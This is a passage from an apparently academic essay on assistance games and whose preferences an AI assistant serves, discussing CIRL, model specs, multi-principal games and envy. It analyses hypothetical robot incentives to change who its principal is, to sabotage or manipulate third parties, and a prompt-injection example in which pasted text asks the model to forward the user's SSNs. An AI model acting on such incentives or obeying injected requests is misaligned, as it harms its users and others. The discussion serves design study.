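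If a label can move to a new person, the robot may also have a reason to move it. Say the robot can earn a reward of 6 a day from Ana, who is hard to please, and could earn 9 from Ben, who is easygoing. If its reward each day comes from whoever holds the account that day, it gains 3 a day by getting the account transferred to Ben. Transferring the account might take less work than changing Ana's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell lists the related open problem of how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences in this way.

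The designer could block this by having the robot count, on all future days, only the reward of whoever holds the account today. But then a transfer to Ben would lower the robot's reward by 6 a day, so the robot would have a reason to obstruct the transfer unless Ana wanted it. A better estimate of θ doesn't help with either incentive. The designer has to make the robot ignore its influence over who its principal is, or prevent it from having that influence.

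### One trained system, many users

A company that offers a chatbot trains one model and runs it in many conversations at once, so it can't train the model to serve a person identified by name. A model with the goal "Ana gets what she asked for" would be useless or even harmful to everyone else. Training can only instill a general rule, such as "help the user", and who "the user" is depends on the conversation.

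Of Perry's two objects, the trained model contains the rule and the conversation supplies the pair. CIRL's designer replaces "I" with H once, before the game begins. For a chatbot, that step happens again at the start of every conversation, when "I want a recipe for soup" becomes a goal about one user. Until then, the model has no particular person's goal to pursue.

Filling the blank for a new user also raises the question of what to keep from the last one. Conitzer observes that game theorists have paid little attention to players who forget, partly because nobody can make a human player forget something on command. Designers of AI systems can choose anything from a system that forgets everything immediately to one that shares all data about all users everywhere. If a system acts for many people, unlimited sharing may threaten their privacy and security, and may also lead it to act against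 the interest of a particular user. Conitzer suggests that when a designer erases a machine's memory as it begins to represent a new user, we may think of the result as more than one agent. On that view the handover problem disappears, because Ben gets a new agent that never served Ana. The price is that Ben's agent starts from nothing, and an assistant's memory is much of what makes it useful. (Whether two running copies of one program are one agent or two is a harder matter, which comes up again with copies of people.)

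The software around the model usually identifies the person it serves. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public document about how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) explains that every message in a conversation has a "role" field, which records where the message came from. Its possible values include "user", "developer" and "assistant" (the model itself). The application sets this field, and the model can't change it.

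The model therefore receives labeled actions, as the robot in CIRL does, but the labels are less reliable. OpenAI used "user" both for what a person types and as a catch-all for other data. When other companies build on the model, it can't tell whether a separate person is involved or how the messages relate to what that person sees. Developers can also insert "assistant" messages that the model never produced. So a model can be wrong about its own past actions as well as the user's, whereas in CIRL both players always know who did what.

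### Whom Claude and GPT serve

AI companies have had to decide whom their models serve, and two of them have published their answers. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new "constitution" for its model Claude, a long document about how Claude should behave and why (Fortune, 2026). In its announcement, Anthropic lists three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. It also wants Claude to be "genuinely helpful", which it explains as "benefiting the operators and users they interact with".

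This short description contains all three kinds of label. Anthropic is a principal by name, and operators and users are by role. The phrase "they interact with" adds a relation to the model, since Claude interacts with different people in each conversation. Anthropic is also a principal, but it isn't one of the people this kind of helpfulness should benefit. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models, and some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

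OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source. In the 2025 version, rules that only OpenAI can set came first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A *developer* was a customer who used OpenAI's models through a programming interface, and a *user* was anyone who used an OpenAI product or a product that a developer had built. If no instructions conflicted, the model was to treat developers and users alike.

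The ranking settles whose instructions prevail, which is different from settling who should benefit. Several of OpenAI's examples show the gap:

- A developer sets up a math tutor for a ninth-grader and tells it not to give away answers. The student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints. The developer's instruction wins, but the lesson is for the student.
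- A user on the free plan, with little money that month, asks about upgrading. The model should not push the paid plan. OpenAI has the highest authority, yet it forbade the model to pursue OpenAI's revenue as a goal.
- Someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI preferred an answer that keeps the magic alive without quite lying, partly because the user might be a parent with a child listening. The message has one sender and perhaps two audiences.

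The problem of the shared speaker can also arise within a single message. Suppose a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any results to a stranger. The whole message is labeled "user", but the user probably didn't write that request. OpenAI wanted the model to draft the summary, point out the odd request, and act on it only if the user confirmed it. More generally, if it's unclear who gave an instruction, the model should ask before doing anything where a mistake could be serious. The careful robot in the kitchen had the same reason to ask about the tea.

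OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026, when it published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI now sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe smaller updates in between, on matters such as teenage users and false premises, and list no change to who counts as a user or a developer.

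Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", so the robot's own label has changed from a role to a name. The new rulebook also has guidance on using past chats and memories to understand what someone wants, which makes it more important to know whose chats and memories they are. If Ben often borrows Ana's account, some of the memories stored there are his, and a model that uses them to interpret her requests will make the mistake about the tea for much longer.

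The new *Model Spec* also gives the user an authority that H doesn't have in CIRL. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If Ana is about to send an angry email, GPT may point out that she could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has made. In CIRL, a request is only evidence about θ, so a robot that was sure enough she would regret the email would not send it. Under OpenAI's rules, a request is also a decision, and how much weight it carries depends on who made it. The label "user" therefore identifies someone with authority, as well as a source of evidence and a beneficiary. A carer might have the authority to order Ana's meals, while a thief with her password would have none, whatever either of them revealed about her tastes.

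Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Is this just authentication?

An engineer could fairly say that identifying the person being served is not a problem special to assistance games. Banks, phones and hospital wards routinely identify people with passwords, fingerprints and badges, without any theory of the first person. On this view, a robot that can't tell Ana from Ben needs better sensors, such as a better microphone.

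This solves much of the problem. In the tea example, the robot acts correctly on the request once it is 75% sure whose voice it hears, and commercial systems can often identify a speaker with much more certainty. Security engineers also have methods for delegating and revoking permission, which would let Ben order Ana's meals without letting him sell her house. In 2025, OpenAI compared limits on what a model may do for a user to one of these methods, the principle of giving each program only the access it needs.

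Authentication establishes who made a request, but not whom the request is for. Ana can prove her identity and then ask for milk for the baby. Ben can prove that he is Ana's carer and ask for dinner at five, but the robot still has to judge whether that time suits her or him. A bank's computer doesn't need this information, because it only checks that Ana may make a payment and then makes it, whoever benefits. A robot in an assistance game fills in whatever the request left out by estimating somebody's wants, so it has to determine whose wants to estimate.

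Authentication also compares a person with a record, and someone must first decide what the record should contain. A fingerprint reader can't determine whether the robot belongs to Ana or to whoever holds her job, or what it should do after she dies. For some of these questions, designers could copy the rules from law and contracts that apply to human agents, but they would still be choosing a label.

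Finally, unlike an ordinary login system, a robot can gain from accepting the wrong person. If its reward comes from whoever holds the account, it would gain 3 a day in reward by accepting Ben's claim to be its new principal, so it is a poor judge of that claim. A designer can reduce the danger by having separate software do the checking, much as OpenAI has the application, not the model, set the role of each message.

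## When several people each want something for themselves

A robot that serves both Ana and Ben has a problem when their wants conflict, even if it never mistakes one person for the other. Suppose it is booking the last train home, one seat is left, and each of them wants that seat.

They want the same thing in Lewis's sense, since each wants to have the property of getting the seat. Kant made fun of this kind of harmony in *The Critique of Practical Reason* by recalling King Francis I's pledge about the Emperor Charles V, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both men wanted Milan. Kant was answering writers who thought that the desire for happiness could serve as a universal law because everyone has it. He replied that such a law would produce the opposite of harmony, because each person's desire has a different object, his own welfare.

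Replacing "I" with a label makes the conflict visible. The table compares the want for the seat with an impersonal want, that the river have a bridge:

| Want | Outcome | Score with i = Ana | Score with i = Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I get the seat" | Ana gets it | 1 | 0 |
| "I get the seat" | Ben gets it | 0 | 1 |
| "The river has a bridge" | It has one | 1 | 1 |
| "The river has a bridge" | It has none | 0 | 0 |

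A CIRL designer keeps only the human's column and gives it to both the human and the robot. A robot that serves two people has to keep both people's columns. The two columns are identical for the bridge, so Ana, Ben and the robot still share a goal. But Ana and Ben started from the same centered utility function for the seat too, and there their columns are opposed.

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about belief. If David Hume and a madman called Heimson each believe "I am Hume", they ascribe the same property to themselves, but Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, so it is hard to say that they agree. In *First-Person Propositions*, Caie and Ninan (2025) conclude that two people agree only if they believe the same proposition. They treat ascribing a property to oneself as a separate relation, called self-ascription. Their argument concerns belief and knowledge, but the same distinction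 applies to Ana and Ben's wants. Each wants to have the same property, having the seat, but the propositions they want to be true, that Ana has the seat and that Ben has it, cannot both be true.

### Adding up the rewards

The usual way to serve two people is to maximize a weighted sum of their rewards, w_A R_A + w_B R_B. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) traces this recommendation to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. With equal weights of 1, the sum is 1 if Ana gets the seat and 1 if Ben does. The robot will book the seat for one of them, because an empty seat is worth 0, but it is indifferent between Ana and Ben. Learning more about θ won't break the tie, since the robot already knows exactly what each of them wants.

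Now suppose Ana has hurt her ankle, so the seat is worth 6 to her and 4 to Ben. Given these values, the robot would book it for Ana. But if it has to ask them and takes their answers as true, Ben can get the seat by saying 7, and Ana can get it back by saying 8. If the scale stops at 10, each does best to say 10 whatever the other says. The robot then tosses a coin, and the expected total value falls from 6 to 5.

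Even if the robot watched them instead of asking, it couldn't determine the scale of each person's rewards. If all of Ana's rewards were ten times larger, a perfectly rational Ana would make the same choices. Russell lists comparing the strength of different people's preferences among the open problems in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

Fixed weights have another defect when the two people have different beliefs. Suppose the train leaves tomorrow, Ana is 90% sure it will rain by then, and Ben is 90% sure it won't. A coin toss gives each an expected reward of 0.5. Promising the seat to Ana if it rains and to Ben if it stays dry gives each an expected reward of 0.9. Both prefer the promise, but a robot with fixed weights never has a reason to make it. With equal weights it is indifferent, and with unequal weights it always favors the same person. *Servant of Many Masters*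 shows that a policy that captures all such gains must, over time, give more priority to the person whose beliefs better predicted the robot's observations, rather like settling a bet.

### Assistance games with several principals

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends CIRL to a robot that acts for N people, each with a private reward function. The robot maximizes a *social welfare function*, which combines everyone's rewards into one number. The paper mostly uses the sum, though a designer could have the robot maximize the reward of whoever is worst off. Each person maximizes only her own reward, so the players no longer have identical payoffs, and a person may gain by misleading the robot.

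People whose first-person wants are exactly alike can conflict just as badly as people whose wants differ, as the seat example shows. The paper attributes the conflict to different preferences, but the game covers both cases because it gives each person a separate, labeled reward function.

People act while the robot watches, and then the robot acts. A person's payoff is a weighted average of what she earns from her own demonstration and what she gets from the robot's actions. If her earnings from the demonstration count for very little, the demonstration is effectively a vote, and a result about voting applies. The philosopher Allan Gibbard called a procedure *straightforward* if everyone has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other people do. In 1973 he proved that a straightforward procedure that doesn't use chance must either allow only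 two outcomes or let one person choose the outcome. In 1978 he extended the theorem to procedures that do use chance, proving that a straightforward one must be a random mixture of procedures with two outcomes and procedures in which one person picks from a menu of lotteries.

The contest for the seat has only two outcomes, so Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out a dominant strategy. Ana and Ben's dominant strategy is to say 10, so the robot learns nothing about who wants the seat more.

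In a simulation, Fickinger and colleagues looked for the best way to mislead a robot that used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. Two people each showed the robot one path across a grid, and the robot fitted a single reward function to both paths. One person cared about two of the grid's three features. If the other person cared only about one of those two, her best choice was the path she would have taken anyway. If she cared only about the third feature, she did better by taking a different path. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), describes the general tactic as acting as if one likes or dislikes something more than one really does. It also proves that a computer can find the best path for misleading the robot in polynomial time, so designers can't count on manipulation being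 too hard to compute.

**The bandit apprentice.** The first paper's main example is a game named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing repeatedly among slot machines. Several people take turns choosing an option, and each knows what every option is worth to her. The robot sees who chose what, but not the rewards. In each round it can give the controls to one of them or choose an option itself. To put everybody on the same scale, the paper assumes that each person's rewards for the options add up to 1. (If the seat is all there is to choose, this gives Ana and Ben 1 each for getting it, and her ankle no longer counts.)

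Honest people can still leave the robot in the dark. Suppose Ana and Ben could also share a taxi. The rewards below come from an example in the follow-up paper:

| Option | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the seat | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| They share a taxi | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ben gets the seat | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The taxi is best overall, but neither of them will ever choose it for themselves. The robot therefore can't distinguish this case from one where both of them hate taxis. If it keeps booking the seat, it loses 0.2 in every round. A robot that watches one perfectly rational person and then copies her favorite loses nothing, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several such people the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

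They have better news about honesty, because in this game lying costs something. Say each person has T turns, after which the robot acts once. It treats the option that each person chose most often as her vote, and picks the option with the most votes. To change her vote, Ana would have to pass over her favorite on at least half of her turns, at a cost of at least 0.2 each time. The robot's one action can't be worth more than 0.6 to her, so changing her vote can't pay if

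0.2 × T/2 > 0.6, or T > 6.

In general, voting honestly is a dominant strategy if T > 2C/ε, where each person's favorite outcome is worth less than C to her and, unless it ties with her second choice, beats it by more than ε. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, even though the procedure has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes, because voting itself brings rewards.

Without this voting rule, the guarantee is weaker. If T > 0.6/(0.1 × 0.2) = 30, Ana does worse by choosing her favorite on less than 90% of her turns than by always choosing it, but she might still gain from an occasional lie.

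The follow-up paper calls a game *collegial* if people get a large enough part of their reward through their own actions. Let c be how much a person's own demonstration matters to her, relative to what the robot does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, every procedure is straightforward when c > M. For a single choice, this is because a lie reduces the reward from her demonstration by at least c, and the robot's later actions can't add more than M. If rewards needn't be whole numbers, the condition is c > M/g, where g is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one. For Ana and Ben, M/g is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so more than three quarters of what they care about would have to come from their own choices.

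Smaller values of c also help. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara vote on three options, with ties broken at random. Ana values the options at x, y and z, from best to worst, where x + y + z = 1. She can gain by voting for her second choice only if one of the others has voted for it and the other has voted for her third. An honest vote would produce a three-way tie, worth ⅓ to her, while switching would make her second choice win, worth y. So she has a reason to lie if y > ⅓, which is true for one third of the possible values. If c = 1, she also gives up x − y by switching, so she has a reason to lie only if 2y > x + ⅓, which is true for one ninth of the possible values.

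In a simulated grid, though, the strategic person became honest only when c was above about 100, so the condition can be demanding. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that pranksters trained in under a day to make racist remarks. They suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences for the person making them. That is plausible, but people also hold back their honest opinions at work.

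Both papers also address the missing taxi. In a simplified model, the robot carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen that option before, so she chooses options in order of preference. An option gets 1 point for each person who ranks it first, ½ for second and ⅓ for third. The robot then picks an option at random. Half the time every option has an equal chance, and half the time each option's chance is proportional to its points. The best possible total is at most a constant times √(n log n) times the expected total, where n is the number of options. This guarantee covers the worst case, and Ana and Ben gain little from the method. The taxi gets 2 × ½ = 1 point and each way of assigning the seat gets 1⅓, so they take the taxi about 30% of the time, for an expected total of 0.66. A coin toss for the seat would give 0.6.

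These are early results about small problems, and both papers present them that way. They also don't help with the original contest between Ana and Ben, because if only the robot can provide the seat, neither of them earns anything through their own actions and c is zero. Even if both were honest, somebody would still have to choose the weights.

### Assistants with several users

A later paper, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), studies a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare pairs of outputs and an algorithm infers what they prefer. It shows that one person can make the outcome of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating her preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody. It then uses Gibbard's theorem to prove that, in the worst case, any method that always makes honesty the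 best strategy achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward for k people.

A partial solution is to estimate how much each person cares about each feature, take the median across people, and choose a policy cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. One extreme report barely changes the median, and the incentive to lie shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons. The outcome approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow.

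The proof requires that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. This isn't possible when three people want one seat, because their chances of getting it can't add up to more than 1. Taking the median weight for each feature can also erase first-person wants. Ana puts a weight of 1 on "Ana has the seat", while Ben and Cara put 0 on it, so the median is 0. The same happens to "Ben has the seat" and "Cara has the seat", so a robot that used the median would place no value on giving the seat to anyone.

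Researchers have also begun to test chatbots on conflicts between users. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, build on the 2020 work and describe the assistant's task as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. Somebody outside the system sets the weights. In one of their tests, the model gets instructions from several people of different ranks, such as a chief executive who wants to halt a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. The model should follow the higher-ranking person where they conflict and carry out every instruction that remains. Conflict made nearly all of the models less accurate:

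| Model | Accuracy when instructions agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |

Scheduling a meeting that suited everyone was harder. The best of the 26 models, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80% of the time. This may be partly because the models' interfaces offered only one "user" role, so Yang and colleagues had to put everyone's messages into it and label who wrote each one.

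These tests measure whether a model can apply a rule about whose want prevails. If Ana outranks Ben, the rule gives her the seat. Yang and colleagues stress that their ranking is a setting of the test, not a recommendation, and they leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. For robots, *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes settling conflicts by weighing arguments for and against the options. It warns that a language model deciding alone may be biased and that its decision wouldn't be transparent.

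Ana and Ben could also have separate agents. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) developed a 75-item test for agents that work for one principal while dealing with someone whose interests may differ, such as a vendor. The agent has to resist pressure from the other party without refusing its own principal's reasonable requests. If Ana's and Ben's agents are both loyal, each again has a single principal, and the two agents negotiate over the seat. Most research on assistance games, including the work by Laidlaw and colleagues and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, still assumes a single human.

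### Wants about "us"

Suppose Ana and Ben play for the same football team, the Reds, and each wants "that we win". Replacing "we" with "the Reds" gives both of them the same reward function, as when two people want a bridge, so a robot can serve them both. If Ben played for the Blues, the same words would give two opposed reward functions, as when two people want the same seat.

A team might also have wants of its own. In *Collective De Se Thoughts and Centered Worlds*, Liao (2014) gives some reasons to take seriously the idea that groups have thoughts, without insisting that they do. In one example, five musicians each write part of a song, and the parts come together. Each musician believes at most "I wrote part of a song", but the band's belief "we wrote a new song" explains why it finally releases its album.

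Liao then argues that centered worlds can't represent some of these thoughts. Two bands, New Found Glory and International Superheroes of Hardcore, are on tour together and have the same five members. The Superheroes have just finished, and New Found Glory believes "we are performing next". Representing this belief requires a center that picks out New Found Glory and not the Superheroes. A point in space and time can't do this, because both bands are wherever their members are. The inhabitants of the world at that time can't do it either if a band consists only of its members, because the same five people make up both bands.

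The same problem arises with wants. If New Found Glory and the Superheroes both want the last slot at a festival, a utility function centered on the five musicians who make up both bands can't give different values to one band getting the slot and the other getting it.

Liao considers several ways out, each with a drawback. We could say that there is only one band with two names, but people don't talk about bands that way. We could deny that groups have thoughts, or give up centered worlds, which are useful for many other purposes. Or we could treat each band as an individual distinct from its members, and accept that many more things exist. The last option is easy for an engineer, because a booking system can keep a separate record for each band and use "New Found Glory has the slot" as a feature of the state.

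To be labelled H, however, a group needs a record, actions the robot can learn from, and a reward parameter. An email signed by all five musicians might come from either band, so the robot has to know in what capacity they wrote it. A group also may not have a reward parameter. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara decide by majority vote where their household will go on holiday. Ana's order of preference is coast, mountains, city. Ben's is mountains, city, coast, and Cara's is city, coast, mountains. Two of the three prefer the coast to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to the city, and two prefer the city to the coast. No reward function can rank the three places that way.

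A designer can avoid such cycles by using another rule to work out what the household wants, such as adding up its members' rewards. The game then has one H and one reward function, as in CIRL, but Ben can still get his way by exaggerating how much he loves the mountains.

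## Wants about one's own part in the outcome

Even when a single robot serves only Ana, some of her wants about her own part in the outcome can be awkward to share with it. She may want to reach a summit by her own effort, to run faster than Ben, or to be the person Ben loves. Replacing "I" with H turns each want into a goal for two players, but the robot's reward function may not be able to express the want, and it may be a mistake to let a robot share it.

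### The chair and the mango

The economist Amartya Sen described a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if a bossy host put her in it, but she won't rush to take it herself. Someone who prefers mangoes to apples may also leave the last mango in the basket but be pleased if somebody forces it on her. Sen called such preferences *chooser-dependent*.

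Sen argued that the guest may be content with who sits where and still dislike having arranged it that way. He therefore rejected the obvious explanation that she is thinking of the people who will get worse chairs. Instead, he distinguished the *culmination outcome*, in which she has the chair, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which includes the act of choosing.

Sen's notation gives a person a separate preference ordering for each possible chooser. Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, argues for a single ordering of more detailed alternatives. "She takes the chair" and "the host gives her the chair" describe different courses of events, so she can rank one above the other within that ordering.

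Ferrante thinks that a first-person element remains, and illustrates it by putting Sen himself at the party. Compare three things that Sen might consider:

- The 1998 Nobel prize winner in economics takes the best chair.
- Amartya Sen takes the best chair.
- I take the best chair.

Sen won that prize, so all three describe the same man sitting down. Ferrante expects Sen to be happier with the *de dicto* version, about the prize winner, than with the *de se* version, about "I", because honoring a laureate is a pleasant thought and grabbing a chair is not. Ferrante is less sure about the version with Sen's name, which might not bring the prize to mind. Lewis's theory accounts for these differences by giving the three wants different objects.

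The robot can mostly ignore this refinement. In CIRL, H always knows who she is, so the robot needs only the value she places on taking the chair when she knows that she is the one taking it. It must still distinguish her taking the chair from her being given it.

### Rewards for states and rewards for actions

Suppose Ana is the guest and the robot can show people to their seats. Her rewards might be:

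| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ana takes an ordinary chair | 6 |
| Ana takes the best chair | 3 |
| The robot seats Ana in the best chair | 10 |

The last two rows end with Ana in the same place, but the general CIRL reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) can give them different values because it takes both players' actions as inputs. Later in the same paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues narrow the reward to φ(s)ᵀθ, a weighted sum of state features, to make good demonstrations easier to compute. If the state records only who is sitting where, this reward must give both rows the same value.

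Adding "how Ana got her chair" to the state solves this, so it makes little difference whether the actions or the state record who did what.

Without that record, the robot also infers the wrong preferences. It sees Ana walk past the best chair and take an ordinary one, and concludes that she prefers ordinary chairs. From then on it seats her in one, for a reward of 6 instead of 10, and grows more confident with every party she attends. It makes a different mistake about the mango. Suppose Ana takes a mango when there are several and an apple when only one mango is left, and that the two situations are equally common. If the robot's only features are "H has a mango" and "H has an apple", the weights that best fit her behavior are equal, so the robot infers that she doesn't care which fruit she gets.

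A better model also needs suitable evidence. Ana's behavior at the party could come from a dislike of soft cushions or a dislike of helping herself. The robot could tell these apart by seeing which chair she uses when alone in the garden, or how she reacts when a host insists.

A person can be as embarrassed to ask for something as to take it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives orders and a robot that decides whether to follow them. The reward depends on features of the state and the robot's action, so it can be higher when the robot seats the person. But the person's order only gives the robot information and never affects the reward. In this model, a guest who would love the best chair but would be ashamed to ask for it looks like someone who gives bad orders.

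The robot may also be unable to play the host. A guest can accept the best chair with a clear conscience because the host is nobody's servant. If Ana's own robot clears a path to the chair, she and the other guests may feel that she has grabbed it. The reward function can express this difference too, by assigning 10 to the host's invitation and 3 to the robot's. Sharing the want is then harmless, but it leaves the robot with little to do.

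### Doing it oneself

A person who wants to finish a climb unaided has a stronger want of the same kind. Say that reaching the top alone is worth 10 to Ana, reaching it with the robot's help is worth 2, and a bad fall is worth −100. If the robot's help would rule out a fall, and the chance of one without help is p, the robot should keep its distance as long as

10(1 − p) − 100p > 2, or p < 8/110 ≈ 0.07.

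The best assistant therefore stands still and watches for most of the climb. A robot whose reward depended only on Ana's altitude would instead winch her to the top.

"Unaided" describes the whole climb, not just the last step, so the state has to record any help, as it had to record past coffees in the example of wanting coffee on most mornings.

Nobody is worse off if a robot shares this want, but a common way of measuring assistants doesn't account for it. Laidlaw and colleagues reported the share of a Minecraft house that their assistant built. That measure is sensible if the player just wants a house, but if she wants to build it herself, every block the assistant places makes the outcome worse for her.

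### Being ahead of others

Suppose Ana wants to be a faster runner than Ben. A shared reward can easily express this want because "H is faster than Ben" is true or false of the world. But the robot can increase the reward either by coaching Ana or by slowing Ben down, which may be easier. If the robot evaluated the want from its own position, it would try to outrun Ana. Fixing the label H removes that conflict and makes the robot favor Ana over everyone else.

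*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) has a chapter on the complications that people bring to the design of beneficial machines. In slides for a talk that year, posted on the Future of Life Institute's site (2019), Russell lists "nasty" among the ways real people are difficult to serve, and proposes to "zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)".

A simple formula shows why pride and envy belong with sadism. Let w_A and w_B be Ana's and Ben's own well-being, leaving aside what either feels about the other. Let C measure how much Ana cares about Ben, E her envy when he does better, and P her pride when she does. Her overall utility is then

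U_A = w_A + C·w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B)

= (1 + E + P)w_A + (C − E − P)w_B.

A sadist has a negative C, the weight a person's caring puts on someone else's well-being. Envy (E) and pride (P) also lower the coefficient of w_B, Ben's well-being, so Ana can be fond of Ben and still gain from his misfortune. With C = 0.3, E = 0.2 and P = 0.4, her utility is 1.6w_A − 0.3w_B, where w_A is her own well-being. Suppose the robot can use a spare hour either to raise Ana's well-being by 1 or to lower Ben's by 6. The first adds 1.6 to her utility, and the second adds 1.8.

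"Zeroing out" could mean two things. The designer could delete the envy and pride terms, which leaves w_A + 0.3w_B, so that lowering w_B by 6 now reduces the robot's reward by 1.8. Or the designer could replace any negative coefficient on w_B with zero. That leaves 1.6w_A, which makes the robot indifferent to Ben. It would drive over his flower bed to save Ana a second, though it would gain nothing from the harm to Ben itself.

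Deleting the terms is better for Ben, but the robot would have to know C, E and P separately. From Ana's choices, it can learn at most the ratio of the two numbers in her utility, −0.3/1.6 ≈ −0.19. Someone with no envy or pride and a mild dislike of Ben (C = −0.19) would make the same choices. The altruism that Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated in their simulated chefs is a net figure of this kind. A richer model might separate the terms, for example by letting envy matter only when Ben is ahead, but the robot would need to observe Ana both when Ben is ahead and when he is behind.

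Zeroing out seems at odds with Russell's other descriptions of the approach, because deciding that envy doesn't count is a moral judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls for technologies that respond to human values and needs, "whatever they are". In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he prefers the word "preferences" to "values" because it seems to avoid judgmental preconceptions about morality, and he proposes that machines learn to predict "which life that person would prefer".

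These statements are compatible if the robot uses Ana's full utility, envy included, to predict what she will do, and a version without the envy to decide what to do for her. But then Ana and the robot have different payoffs, and she may gain by misleading it. If the robot won't take away Ben's new lamp to satisfy her envy, she can falsely say that the glare keeps her awake.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Russell for a list of challenges that includes antisocial preferences, and draws the more radical conclusion that meeting them requires approaches that don't treat preferences as basic. The case of envy supports this, since the designer needs some basis other than Ana's wants for deciding which of them to ignore.

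A defender of preferences could answer that Ben's wants supply the standard. If the robot served both of them and added Ben's own well-being to Ana's utility, the total would be 1.6w_A + 0.7w_B. Hurting Ben would never in itself raise this total, which protects him from sabotage, but Ana's well-being would count more than twice as much as his, largely because she is proud and envious. So a designer who adds up utilities still has a reason to set the pride and envy terms to zero first.

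Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* also includes human preferences among the possible sources of spite in AI systems. It suggests filtering out human feedback that could select for spite, and not selecting agents for how well they do relative to others. One worry is that an AI without spite may be easier to exploit. For example, Ben might be quicker to take Ana's parking space if he knew her robot would never spend effort on getting back at him. The Center doesn't think this makes reducing spite harmful overall.

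Many wants to win don't need zeroing out, because they also depend on whose actions produce the win. Few runners who want to beat Ben would be satisfied if he lost because a robot had hidden his shoes. If Ana wants to win a fair race, a reward function that includes the fairness condition gives no reward for sabotage, so the robot can help her only by coaching. Deleting her want to win would be a mistake, since it is the reason she wants a coach. The proposal to zero out wants is most convincing for those that sabotage would satisfy.

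### Being chosen as oneself

Ana wants Ben to love her in particular, not just whoever is funny, patient and good at crosswords. The two kinds of love can look alike for years. But suppose Ben met Cara, who is funnier, more patient and better at crosswords than Ana. If he loved whoever best fitted the description, he would move on to Cara.

Lewis's theory gives a way to say what Ana hopes for. Ferrante adapts it to preferences, so that wishing something for a particular guest means wishing it for her under a "suitable" description. For Lewis, a suitable description either captures the person's essence or expresses a relation of acquaintance, such as watching her. Ferrante suspects that acquaintance suits beliefs better than wants, and suggests using the relation of living through something with the other person. On this account, Ben's attachment could be based on the years he has spent doing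 crosswords with Ana, a history Cara can't gain by being funnier.

People don't always want to be chosen as a particular individual. Sen at the garden party would rather get the chair for being the prize winner than for being Sen, and a job applicant may want the employer to choose the best candidate, whoever that is. Ana would be pleased to get a job because she was the best candidate, but hurt to learn that Ben had picked her for that reason.

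A robot with the feature "Ben chooses H" can't tell the two cases apart. The reward has to depend on Ben's attitude, including what he would do if someone like Cara came along. His attitude belongs in the state because it affects what happens next, but neither Ana nor the robot can see it, and CIRL requires that both players see the whole state. A designer can drop this requirement, but planning becomes harder, especially if Ana reads Ben's face better than the robot does, because she then has private information besides θ.

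Sharing Ana's want is risky if the robot's reward function uses the cruder feature. To get Ben to choose Ana, the robot could write jokes for her, which would make her fit the description better but wouldn't make him love her any more for herself. It could also keep Cara away or manipulate Ben's feelings directly. Ben isn't the principal, so his wishes count only as far as Ana cares about them. If she wants him to love her freely, love that the robot has engineered doesn't satisfy her, and the reward function has to exclude it while still allowing help such as reminding her of his birthday.

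Ana is unlikely to get this kind of regard from the robot. A chatbot trained to help "the user" helps her only because she fits that description. A robot with "Ana" in its reward function wouldn't switch to helping Cara, but only because a designer typed Ana's name, and the designer could just as easily have typed another.

### Outcomes without oneself

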